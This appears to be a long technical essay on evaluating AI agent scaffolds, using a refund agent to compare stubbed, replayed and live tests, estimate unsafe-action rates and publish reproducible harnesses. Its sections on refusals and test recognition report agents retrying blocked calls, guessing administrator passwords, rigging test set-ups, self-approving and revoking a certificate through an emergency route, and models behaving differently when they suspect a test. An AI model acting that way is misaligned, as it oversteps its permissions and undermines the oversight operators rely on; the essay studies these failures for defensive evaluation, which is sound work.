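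By October, mocked mode could serve results for several kinds of tool, though Seyedkazemi Ardebili had not yet repeated the evaluation. By default, it now stops with an error if the agent makes a model call that has no recorded answer, if a tool call doesn't match the record, or if a recorded answer is left over at the end. Tools that might change something run live only if the developer has explicitly allowed that type of change. The replay still can't serve a tool's result if the recorder saved only a digest (a short fingerprint) of it, and it reports network connections but doesn't block them.

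A useful statement for the refund test would be: "Model and customer messages come from the recording. All three tools run live on the database as it was before the run, with the clock set to the original date. The replay stops if a prompt differs from the recorded one, and the test ends when the scaffold accepts or rejects the $45 refund." Another developer could tell from this that a pass is evidence about the confirmation check, and that no model read the error message.

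## What results without a live model say about production

A shop that has tested its refund agent offline still doesn't know how often the agent will pay out money it shouldn't. A wrong payout happens when the planner proposes an unsafe action and the scaffold allows it. Stub tests measure only whether the scaffold allows the actions in the scripts.

### Proposal rate and pass-through rate

Call one customer's conversation an episode. Let q be the proposal rate, the share of episodes in which the live planner proposes an unsafe action. Unsafe proposals come in different forms, such as skipping the quote or refunding a different amount from the one the customer accepted. If form f makes up a share s_f of them, and the scaffold lets it through with probability e_f, then

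P(unsafe effect) = q · Σ s_f · e_f

The sum is the pass-through rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner proposes something unsafe in 3% of episodes. Of these proposals, 90% take forms that the developer has scripted, and the scaffold always blocks them. It lets through half of the remaining 10%. Then

0.03 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0015

Suppose a live model attempts an unsafe refund in 3% of episodes, 90% of those attempts take forms scripted in the offline suite, and the scaffold blocks all of the scripted forms but only half of the others. An unsafe refund then goes out in 0.15% of episodes, or 150 times in 100,000, while the suite passes every test. The developer learns from the suite only that the scaffold blocks the scripted forms. The 3% and the 90% have to come from live runs, and the share of unscripted forms that the scaffold blocks is unknown until someone tries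 them. Without that share, the developer can still set an upper limit of 0.3% (0.03 × 0.1) by assuming that the scaffold blocks none of them.

A new model can change both the proposal rate and the mix of forms. If it proposes unsafe actions just as often, but 30% of them take unscripted forms, the rate triples to 0.45% while the offline suite gives the same result as before.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule checker with live models on *τ²-Bench*. Five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks each, once per set-up. Without the checker, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 episodes (2%). In two set-ups with the checker, it blocked 1,702 calls before they ran. Of these, 338 were attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation, which the refund agent's rule also forbids.

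The 1,702 includes repeated attempts and 551 invalid calls, many of which might have done nothing anyway, so it doesn't measure how much harm the checker prevented. The zero covers only the rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote as code. When a language model judged the agents against the full written policy, it flagged 9.7% of episodes run without the checker and 6.5% of those run with its better version. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements that the coded rules left out.

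A scaffold can also get a low pass-through rate by blocking legitimate work. On a second benchmark, which tests attacks, the checker could not approve any changes to data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### Why reweighting scripted runs doesn't work

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how one process behaves from samples of another, by giving more weight to the samples that the first process would produce more often. In the product formula for a run, the user and environment terms are the same for a stub and a live model, so they cancel. The weight of a run is then

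w(run) = ∏ₜ π_live(aₜ | hₜ) / π_stub(aₜ | hₜ)

Averaging the weighted outcomes of the stub's runs gives the live model's average outcome only if the stub has some chance of taking every action that the live model might take. Runs that the stub never produces are missing from the average, however common they are with the live model.

Suppose the developer runs `confirm_first` and `skip_quote` equally often, and the customer always says yes. In the example above, the live model behaves safely in 97% of episodes, skips the quote in 2.7% and does something unsafe and unscripted in 0.3%. If the safe episodes all follow `confirm_first`, the weights are 0.97 / 0.5 = 1.94 and 0.027 / 0.5 = 0.054. Neither script leads to an unsafe refund, so the weighted estimate is zero, although the true rate is 0.15%. The average weight is 0.997 instead of 1 because neither script covers the unscripted 0.3%. This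 gap shows that some behavior is missing, but not what the scaffold would have done with it. Calculating the weights also requires the live model's probabilities, so the evaluation would no longer be offline.

A stub that chose actions at random would cover more sequences. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, any particular sequence would come up about once in 100,000 runs, and running that many is feasible offline. But an agent also writes messages and fills in amounts, and no developer can list every possible message or amount.

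Reweighting does work for live runs that over-represent some kinds of conversation. Suppose disputes make up 2% of a shop's traffic, and the developer tests 500 disputes and 500 ordinary requests. The agent fails 20 of the disputes and one of the ordinary requests. The raw failure rate is 2.1%, but weighting each kind by its share of traffic gives a production estimate of 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.28%. This works because the real model took part in both kinds of conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) suggests a similar correction for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

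### Repeated tests and perfect scores

If an agent completes n independent, randomly chosen live episodes without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule doesn't apply to repeated runs of an offline suite, because a deterministic script gives the same result every time. Passing 33 scripts 100 times each therefore counts as 33 results rather than 3,300, and doesn't show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Rerunning the suite can show whether the harness is deterministic, but adds no other evidence.

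The rule doesn't apply to a single pass through the suite either, because the developer chose the scripts. Agent libOS passed all 33 of its scripted tasks, but that doesn't mean its failure rate in production is below 9%. The scripts aren't a sample of ordinary traffic, since many of them attempt something forbidden. A score below 100% wouldn't give the production failure rate either, because it depends on the mix of cases in the suite, as with masking.

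### What a live model does after a refusal

After a payment call is refused, a stub does what its script specifies, whereas a live model might ask for confirmation, repeat the call or look for another way to send the money.

In tests by Sankar and colleagues, models made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions when the checker reported only that a call had not gone through. In 34 cases, they met the missing requirement and then completed the action. When the checker also named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell to 719, for 526 actions, and 48 of those actions eventually succeeded. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations, though the two-percentage-point gain from explanations could be due to chance.

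*MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call, or try other blocked calls, until their budget runs out. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents worked on tasks in which every legitimate fix stayed blocked, and some tried to get around the block by guessing administrator passwords or altering the test set-up so that it ran a substitute for a locked file. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of these runs, and the three models with the next-highest rates did so in 3% to 4%. Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had seen enough evidence to stop. Giving the agents a tool for reporting that they were blocked prevented most of these requests.

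The wording of the refusal can matter too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) restarted coding agents from 100 points in earlier work and gave them a file they could read but not edit. The agents acted improperly in 87% to 94% of runs, but they may have taken the error for a broken permission to fix. When the project's instructions said not to edit such files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped acting improperly altogether, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs.

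A check on one action may only delay the harm. In an example from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent had instructions not to revoke a security certificate without a manager's approval. It tried to approve the request itself, from an account outside the approval group. After the user prompted it four more times, it revoked the certificate through an emergency option. If the shop later added a store-credit tool without a confirmation check, its agent might similarly issue store credit when a refund was blocked.

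In the worked example, an unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of getting through (0.1 × 0.5). If the agent reacts to refusals by trying up to three more routes, each with the same independent chance, the probability that one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and the share of episodes with an unsafe refund rises from 0.15% to 0.56%. Repeating the same call adds no risk if the check is deterministic and nothing else has changed.

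A developer can study this behaviour with fewer runs by having a stub take the first actions and handing over to the live model straight after the refusal. Every run then includes a refusal, instead of about three in 100. But the live model continues from actions it didn't choose and might never have taken. The resulting rate also applies only to that situation, so the developer still has to multiply it by how often the situation arises to estimate the overall rate.

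### Constraining the live model

A developer can also make the live agent behave more like a script by restricting what it can do at each step. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether this makes an agent's runs more repeatable. The harness moved the agent through four fixed stages, allowed one tool at each, checked every tool's output and retried failed steps a limited number of times. The agents had to calculate expected losses on 12 loans or classify ten contract clauses. Two open-weight models did each task 100 times per condition.

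The reproducibility rate in the study is the share of runs whose whole trace matches the most common trace exactly. After the first results, Dhage added a check on the plan that the model writes before it starts:

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | With plan check | Running time with plan check, against no harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% | −14% |
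| Contract clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% | −25% |
| Loan losses | Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% | +47% |
| Contract clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% | +41% |

The first harness significantly improved the rate in one of the four combinations and worsened it in two. In the fourth, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents' tools, stages and outputs were almost the same in every successful run, with or without the harness. Most of the variation was in the wording of the plan, for example "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. Dhage thinks that chance decided which wording was most common in each batch of runs. But chance is an unlikely explanation for one of the declines, which had a p-value below 0.001, so the harness may also have changed how the models phrased their plans.

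The plan check requires the model to write its plan as a list of stages and tools, and the harness prompts it again if the list doesn't match the permitted sequence. The trace then records the approved list instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording can no longer appear in it. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in what Dhage measured. The abstract reports perfect reproducibility in all four combinations, but the detailed results give 98% for one, where the model twice failed to call a tool.

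The plan check used 2% to 5% more tokens than the first harness, though still 15% to 17% fewer than running without a harness. It made Gemma much slower, perhaps because Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan. Both tasks have one correct order of steps, so the results may not carry over to an agent that has to decide what to do next.

For the refund agent, constraints are most useful when they make unsafe actions impossible. If the scaffold filled in the refund amount from the confirmed quote, the model couldn't refund $45 after a $40 quote. The developer could then test that behaviour with a stub, because code would control it.

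### When a model recognises a test

Live runs with a scripted user can also give the wrong proposal rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Tests with a stub planner avoid this problem because they contain no model.

Current models are good at recognising tests when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The most obvious clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider mix of conversations. Given a random evaluation and a random real conversation, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

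A model that can recognise a test may not think about the possibility unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave models chances to sabotage AI safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These figures probably underestimate how often the models suspected a test, since a model may not mention its suspicion.

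Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment, which includes the user's messages and the tools' replies. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in a realistic copy of a coding assistant, the best model could tell the runs from real use only 62% of the time. Sabotage tasks run in the same environment still looked like tests. A refund is an ordinary task, so a developer who makes the customer and the shop's data realistic can probably avoid much of the suspicion.

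A scripted customer could easily be one of the clues a model uses to recognize a test. Li and colleagues used short sets of questions to help each model identify tests. One question was whether a conversation seems planned in advance or has spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-ups that react to what was said. This question was in the best set for four of the six models they examined. Fixed messages are planned in advance and don't react. A user built from question-answer pairs does react, but would look odd if it kept repeating "I'm not sure what to say to that." The evidence is indirect because the study didn't compare scripted users with free ones.

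Better wording alone may not make simulated users convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an attempt to make the simulated users in automated safety tests write more like people. After the change, a judge model mistook the user's first message for a real one 47% of the time, up from 23%, but whole conversations were no more convincing, partly because they followed too neat a storyline. A scripted conversation that goes straight from request to quote to "yes" has the same weakness, although many real refunds are just as simple.

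Making such tests more realistic can increase or decrease concerning behaviour. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, it rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), more realistic scenarios reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, but some models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it was less obvious. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a more realistic test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better behaved.

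Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites an incident report about agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation while they were acting on the real internet. A model that behaves worse when it thinks its environment is simulated could therefore behave worse in production.

### Which set-up supports which claim

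The table assumes that a replay runs the tools live and takes the model's answers from the recording:

| Claim | Stub planner | Replay | Live model, scripted user | Live model, people | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold blocks a particular unsafe action | Yes | Yes, if it was recorded | Only if the model tries it | Only if the model tries it | Only if the model tries it |
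| A fix would have stopped a past incident | Yes, if someone scripts it | Yes | Only if it recurs | Only if it recurs | Only if it recurs |
| How often the model proposes unsafe actions | No | No | For these scripts only | For these tasks and people | Yes, if the traces show it |
| What the model does after a refusal | No | No | Yes, for these scripts | Yes | Yes |
| How often customers get the right result | No | No | No | Roughly | Yes, if someone checks outcomes |
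| Which of two models is better | No | No | Large differences only | Yes, with enough people | Yes, if customers are assigned at random |
| Failures in one episode in 100,000 | No rate | No rate | Rarely | Rarely | Only after they happen, with heavy traffic |

"People" in the table means participants acting as customers. The studies that replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people found errors large enough to matter, so even a large difference measured with a scripted user is worth checking with people.

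A simulated user's approval isn't good evidence that the result is right. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The image tool failed for both. One agent delivered files and the other only prompts for making the images, but the simulated user was similarly positive about both.

Monitoring has to cover the whole trace. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which runs live models against mock services and records every tool call, data access and message between agents. Many violations happened during runs that still ended with a correct answer, and longer runs had more of them. A shop that monitors only its refunds table would miss an agent that read another customer's order.

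### From live traces to new scripts

In a sensible programme, the developer runs the layer tests, the stub plans and the replays of past incidents on every code change, because they are cheap. The developer also uses findings from live runs to improve these tests.

Before switching models or editing the prompt, the developer adds live runs and records every unsafe proposal, including the blocked ones. Counting blocked proposals lets the developer learn much more from a limited number of runs. At the invented rates above, the developer needs about 2,000 live episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe refund go out. The same chance of seeing an unscripted unsafe proposal takes about 1,000 episodes, and the same chance of seeing any unsafe proposal takes only about 100.

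Real conversations make a better starting point than invented ones. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Only the histories are recorded and the new model responds live, so no recorded answer can become outdated. For the refund agent, the developer could cut conversations just before the agent decides on the refund. The new model's decision would then go through the real confirmation check on a restored database, which would test both the decision and the scaffold's response to it.

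Williams and colleagues used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

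The worst prediction was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and production. The method covers only the next response, so it can't show how an agent behaves after several refusals. OpenAI also doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

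Agents need realistic tool results as well. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge then mistook its tests for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. These percentages are rough, because *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges favour whichever transcript they see second.

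If the new version passes, a small group of people can try it before it reaches customers. The shop then monitors it in production and turns any new kind of unsafe proposal into a script. Suppose the shop finds 30 unsafe proposals that no script covers in 10,000 episodes, and 15 of them went through. Ten of these were refunds for a different amount from the one quoted. The developer fixes the amount check and adds scripts to test it. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the rate of unsafe refunds falls from 0.15% to 0.05%.

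Old traces can also help test new rules. Sankar and colleagues reran their checker on the recorded calls and reproduced all 7,720 of its original decisions without calling a model. A shop could likewise run its stored proposals through a revised confirmation check and list every decision that changes.

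## Publishing a harness that others can rerun

A team needs the recorded calls and the checker to recheck old decisions without a model, as Sankar and colleagues did. Outsiders can do the same only if the team publishes both, along with anything else that affected the results. Many papers omit some of this material or publish it in a form that soon stops working.

### How often published code runs

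Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited 104 papers on using language models and agents to validate software vulnerabilities, for example by writing a program that triggers a known flaw. Chen found public code or data for 59 and tried to run 18 of those releases. Ten completed their workflow as published, and another completed it after Chen installed missing packages. This suggests that an outsider could run the code for about a third of the 104 papers (59/104 × 11/18), though 18 is too small a sample for a precise figure.

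Most of the obstacles were mundane. Five releases had no list of required software packages in the expected place, two had a list that the standard installer couldn't read, and four relied on outside services or datasets. Two other papers linked to a site that hosts code anonymously during peer review, and the links expired before Chen could download the files.

*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. They succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The success rate was 10% (13 of 132) for papers whose authors had released no code and 22% (60 of 268) for the others. The agents used far less computing time than they were allowed, so a more persistent agent or a person might have done better. But some failures came from unclear releases or careless reading of them. In one group of papers, an agent measured the wrong released file in 18 of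 136 attempts.

Neither audit covers agent evaluations in general, so they give only a rough idea of how many of those an outsider could rerun.

### What a release should contain

A manifest is a file that lists everything behind each result. For the refund agent, one entry might look like this, with invented values:

```
result:     40 of 40 unconfirmed refunds blocked
label:      stubbed
command:    ./rebuild.sh table-2
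code:       commit 4e1f09c, no uncommitted changes
container:  sha256:9b7d...
tasks:      refund-tasks 1.3, sha256:51ac...
database:   shop-data 1.1, clock set to 8 October 2026
planner:    scripts/unsafe/, 40 files
user:       scripts/customer_yes.py
seed:       7
oracle:     grade.py, same commit
traces:     traces/table-2/, 40 files
model:      none
```

The commit identifies the exact version of the code, and the container packages the programs and libraries that the harness needs. The container's digest, the string after `sha256`, identifies an exact copy, whereas a label such as `latest` may later refer to a different one. For a live result, the entry also needs the provider, the dated model name, the settings, the full prompts and the dates of the runs.

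Zhang used a manifest to generate the published numbers for Agent libOS. The manifest records each results file's digest, the command that produced the file, the source version and the metrics the file should contain. A script checks these and writes the numbers into the paper. If a file is missing or has changed, the paper won't build. This prevents copying errors and mismatched versions, but a wrong number in an unchanged file would still pass.

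Zhang also keeps ordinary model failures in the results and doesn't retry them. After an infrastructure failure, Zhang may rerun the whole affected group of tasks, but keeps the failed attempt and the reason for it. Selective retries can greatly inflate a score. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its developer retries every failure once without disclosing it, the reported rate will be about 91%.

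*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks each tool call just before it runs. The paper's manifest has fields for the code, container, benchmark, data, scaffold, models, seed and defence settings. It also stores the numerator and denominator of each score, and a code for any technical failure. With only a percentage, a reader can't tell whether crashed runs were counted as failures or left out.

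The manifest stores only digests of the prompts for the judge and the model that generates attacks. A reader can use a digest to check that they have the right prompt, but can't recover the prompt from it. The release checklist for PACE requires the full text of the agent's and judge's prompts, but doesn't mention the attack generator's.

### Regrading, rerunning and repeating

A reader can check a published number in several ways:

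| Check | What runs | Model calls | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the tables | Scripts that read stored scores | None | Wrong arithmetic, or scores from the wrong runs |
| Regrade the traces | An oracle, on saved traces and final states | None, unless a model does the grading | Runs that got the wrong grade |
| Rerun the harness | Scaffold, tools and oracle, with scripted or recorded decisions | None | Code that behaves differently on another machine |
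| Repeat the live experiment | Everything, including the model | All of them | A result that depended on luck or on one version of the model |

Li and colleagues found a mistake of the first kind in their own work on PACE. For one benchmark, a script had taken the first forty rows of each results file instead of the forty runs they had selected. They withdrew a figure of 65 successful tasks out of 280, and their table now gives 84 for the full defence. They could recalculate the result from saved records without calling the model again.

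PACE also separates exact replay from live replication. Exact replay feeds the stored model outputs through the defence again and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches, including each decision to allow or block a call. Live replication calls the model again, and Li and colleagues label its results a non-deterministic replication. A mismatch in exact replay means the code or the archive has a problem, while a live result can change by chance.

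*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in simulated 60-day lives. Its release supports two levels of reproduction. Readers can rebuild the paper's tables from exported scores, or they can replay every recorded action in the archived simulator and use the scoring code to recalculate the results from saved reviews. The team's checks passed for all 144 main runs, 720 short permission tests and 39 runs that continued from a saved state.

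Neither level tests whether the reviews were right. Language models judged questions such as whether an assistant had taken a suitable action, and the replay reuses those judgements. Two model reviewers agreed on 92% of a sample of 792 decisions about that question, so new reviews would probably give slightly different scores. The archive includes the material needed for new reviews.

The OptionWorld archive also lacks the complete model requests from the first of three runs, because Zhang and colleagues didn't save them. For the five systems that shared a harness, they could therefore check only the second and third runs to see whether a failing assistant still had the key facts in its input. Repeating the first run would produce new requests and wouldn't recover the missing ones, so a team has to decide what to save before it starts.

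Repeating the live experiment is the most expensive check. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) cites a cost of up to $600 for one run. Repeating each experiment until its uncertainty is small enough, though ideal, quickly becomes too expensive for a team reviewing many papers.

Whoever publishes a harness should also state how close a repeat's score must be to the original to count as reproducing it. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, two single runs would differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × 1.5), so a repeat that scores 3 points lower is no reason to doubt the original score.

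### Which artifact badges an offline suite can earn

ACM recommends three independent types of badge, so a paper can earn any combination. Two of the types have two versions:

| Badge | Main requirement | Can an offline suite earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The files are in a public archive with a permanent identifier | Yes |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The files are documented, complete and runnable, and support the paper's claims | Yes |
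| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The files are also organised and documented well enough for others to build on | Yes |
| Results Validated: Reproduced | Another team gets the main results with the authors' files | Yes, if the main results are offline |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Another team gets the main results with files it built independently | Yes, once another team has built its own harness |

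Conferences apply these rules differently. *Badges*, from sysartifacts, also requires a Functional artifact to include evidence of verification and validation. Under SPLASH 2023's *OOPSLA Artifacts*, a paper can get the Available badge without anyone evaluating its files, and can get either Functional or Reusable, but not both.

The Reproduced badge depends most on whether the result comes from a live model. *Available Badges*, from sysartifacts, requires reviewers to obtain the main results themselves, within an allowed tolerance. For the refund agent's scripted tests, that tolerance can be zero. If the paper's main claim is that a live model skips the quote in 5% of runs, reviewers need access to the model as well as the scripts, and a tolerance that allows for random variation between runs.

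### A harness also reproduces its mistakes

A harness can run without errors for every reader and still give the wrong answer. Chen examined a benchmark of 102 tests meant to trigger known vulnerabilities, took 30 that had reported success, and ran them on software in which the flaw was supposed to be fixed. Twenty still reported success. One of them passes an empty value to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in a way that crashes any version. Anyone who reruns this test will see the same crash and may conclude that it reproduced the vulnerability.

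The figure of 20 out of 30 may be too high because some of the old package sources Chen used for the repaired versions didn't contain the fix. Even so, each test in a release should come with a case that must fail it, such as a refund scaffold without its confirmation check.

τ-bench has had similar problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes them. Some had the wrong passenger details in the answer key, and some asked for actions on dates that had already passed. In others, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail those tasks every time.

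A stub planner that follows the answer key wouldn't reveal that the cancellation is forbidden, because the oracle contains the same wrong result. A scaffold that enforced the policy in code would block the cancellation and so expose the error.

Removing faulty tasks can change a score substantially. Suppose agent A passes 80% of the 26 sound tasks and 30% of the 24 faulty ones, which gives it 56% on the original benchmark. Agent B passes 70% of the sound tasks, and its developers report only that score. B appears to be 14 points better than A, although it is 10 points worse on the sound tasks. The highest score on HAL's leaderboard is 58.8% for the original set and 83.1% for the clean one. The two tables may cover different agents, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the faults, but scores from one table still aren't comparable with scores from the other.

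The clean set has a disadvantage too. It has only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four points, and the choice of tasks strongly affects the score.

Authors can often correct old scores cheaply, depending on what they change:

- If they remove a task, they can recalculate the average from the stored result for each task.
- If they correct an answer key, they can regrade the saved final states and traces, because the agent never saw the key.
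- If they change the customer's instructions, the policy or a tool, they have to run the live agent again, because it might have acted differently.

Every correction should get a new version number and a note listing the affected tasks. The old version should stay available so readers can still check old papers against it. Princeton HAL keeps the original and clean results on separate pages and uses the clean ones in its overall scores.

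A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify a version. Harbor, a tool for running agent benchmarks, offers a later release called τ³-bench, with 375 tasks in four domains, including airline. The command on its page includes the benchmark's name but no version number, so a paper that uses it should also give the version or commit.

### Public scripts, private data and dangerous payloads

Publishing everything makes results easier to check, but developers can then tune an agent to the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. For example, a developer might fix the refund check so that it blocks the $45 refund in the public script but still allows one for $41. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Agents That Matter* that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out test sets or none, and that agents were overfitting to the benchmarks.

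The usual remedy is to write extra cases in the same way and keep them private. The author can publish a digest of the private file at the start, so that they can later prove the file hasn't changed. In a stub test, a single failure on a private case shows a gap in the scaffold. Live scores need more caution because, with 100 public and 100 private tasks and a success rate near 80%, a difference of up to about 11 points between the public and private scores could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

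Private cases are harder for outsiders to check. OptionWorld's public exports leave out the private evaluator cards, but its full archive contains the evaluator's files because readers need them to recalculate the scores. Anyone with that archive could also tune an agent to those files. An author who wants to keep cases secret can ask an independent group to run them, then publish the cases and write new ones.

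Production traces also contain customers' personal data. Redaction has to preserve the connections the harness uses. If a customer's postcode appears in both a message and the database, both need the same invented replacement, or the lookup will fail during replay. Zhang and colleagues removed file paths and some provider data from the public copies of OptionWorld's records and published digests of the original and redacted files. The redacted files still work for replay and scoring, but some requests to the provider need the originals.

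Heavier redaction limits what others can learn. For Agent libOS, Zhang published the fields the oracles need but withheld the unredacted prompts and model responses, so readers can check the reported verdicts but can't study how the model explained a refusal.

Replacing private data with a digest doesn't always hide it. If order numbers run from A00 to A99, anyone can calculate all 100 digests and find the matching one.

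Security tests may contain working attacks. In PACE's public release, Li and colleagues replaced harmful payloads with harmless ones that send data only to a dummy destination on the reader's own machine. The data takes the same route through the tools, so the replacement can still test the defence's code. It may not give the same result with a live model, which could react differently to the new text. Authors can publish the harmless version for everyone and give the original attacks to researchers who agree to conditions of use. They should then state which results need the restricted files.

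### A reporting checklist

Every number in a report should have one of three labels. It is stubbed if a fixed program chose the agent's actions, replayed if the actions came from a recording, and live if a model chose them during the test. Results for the refund agent might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| The scaffold blocked 40 of 40 unconfirmed refunds | Stubbed |
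| The corrected check rejected the $45 refund from one past incident | Replayed |
| The model tried to skip the quote in 3 of 100 runs (95% interval roughly 1% to 8%) | Live, with a scripted user |

If a run starts from a recording and then continues with a live model, the report should state where the live model started. Regrading an old live run doesn't change its label, but the report should name the new oracle.

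For each number, the report should also give:

- the number of passes and attempts, including crashed, excluded and inconclusive runs
- the versions of the code, container, tasks, database and oracle
- the command that rebuilds the number from the stored files
- the scripts and seeds or, for live and replayed results, the exact model name, settings, prompts and dates
- for live results, the number of runs per task and the uncertainty
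- a deliberately broken case that the test correctly fails
- the location of the traces, what the authors removed or withheld, and how to request access
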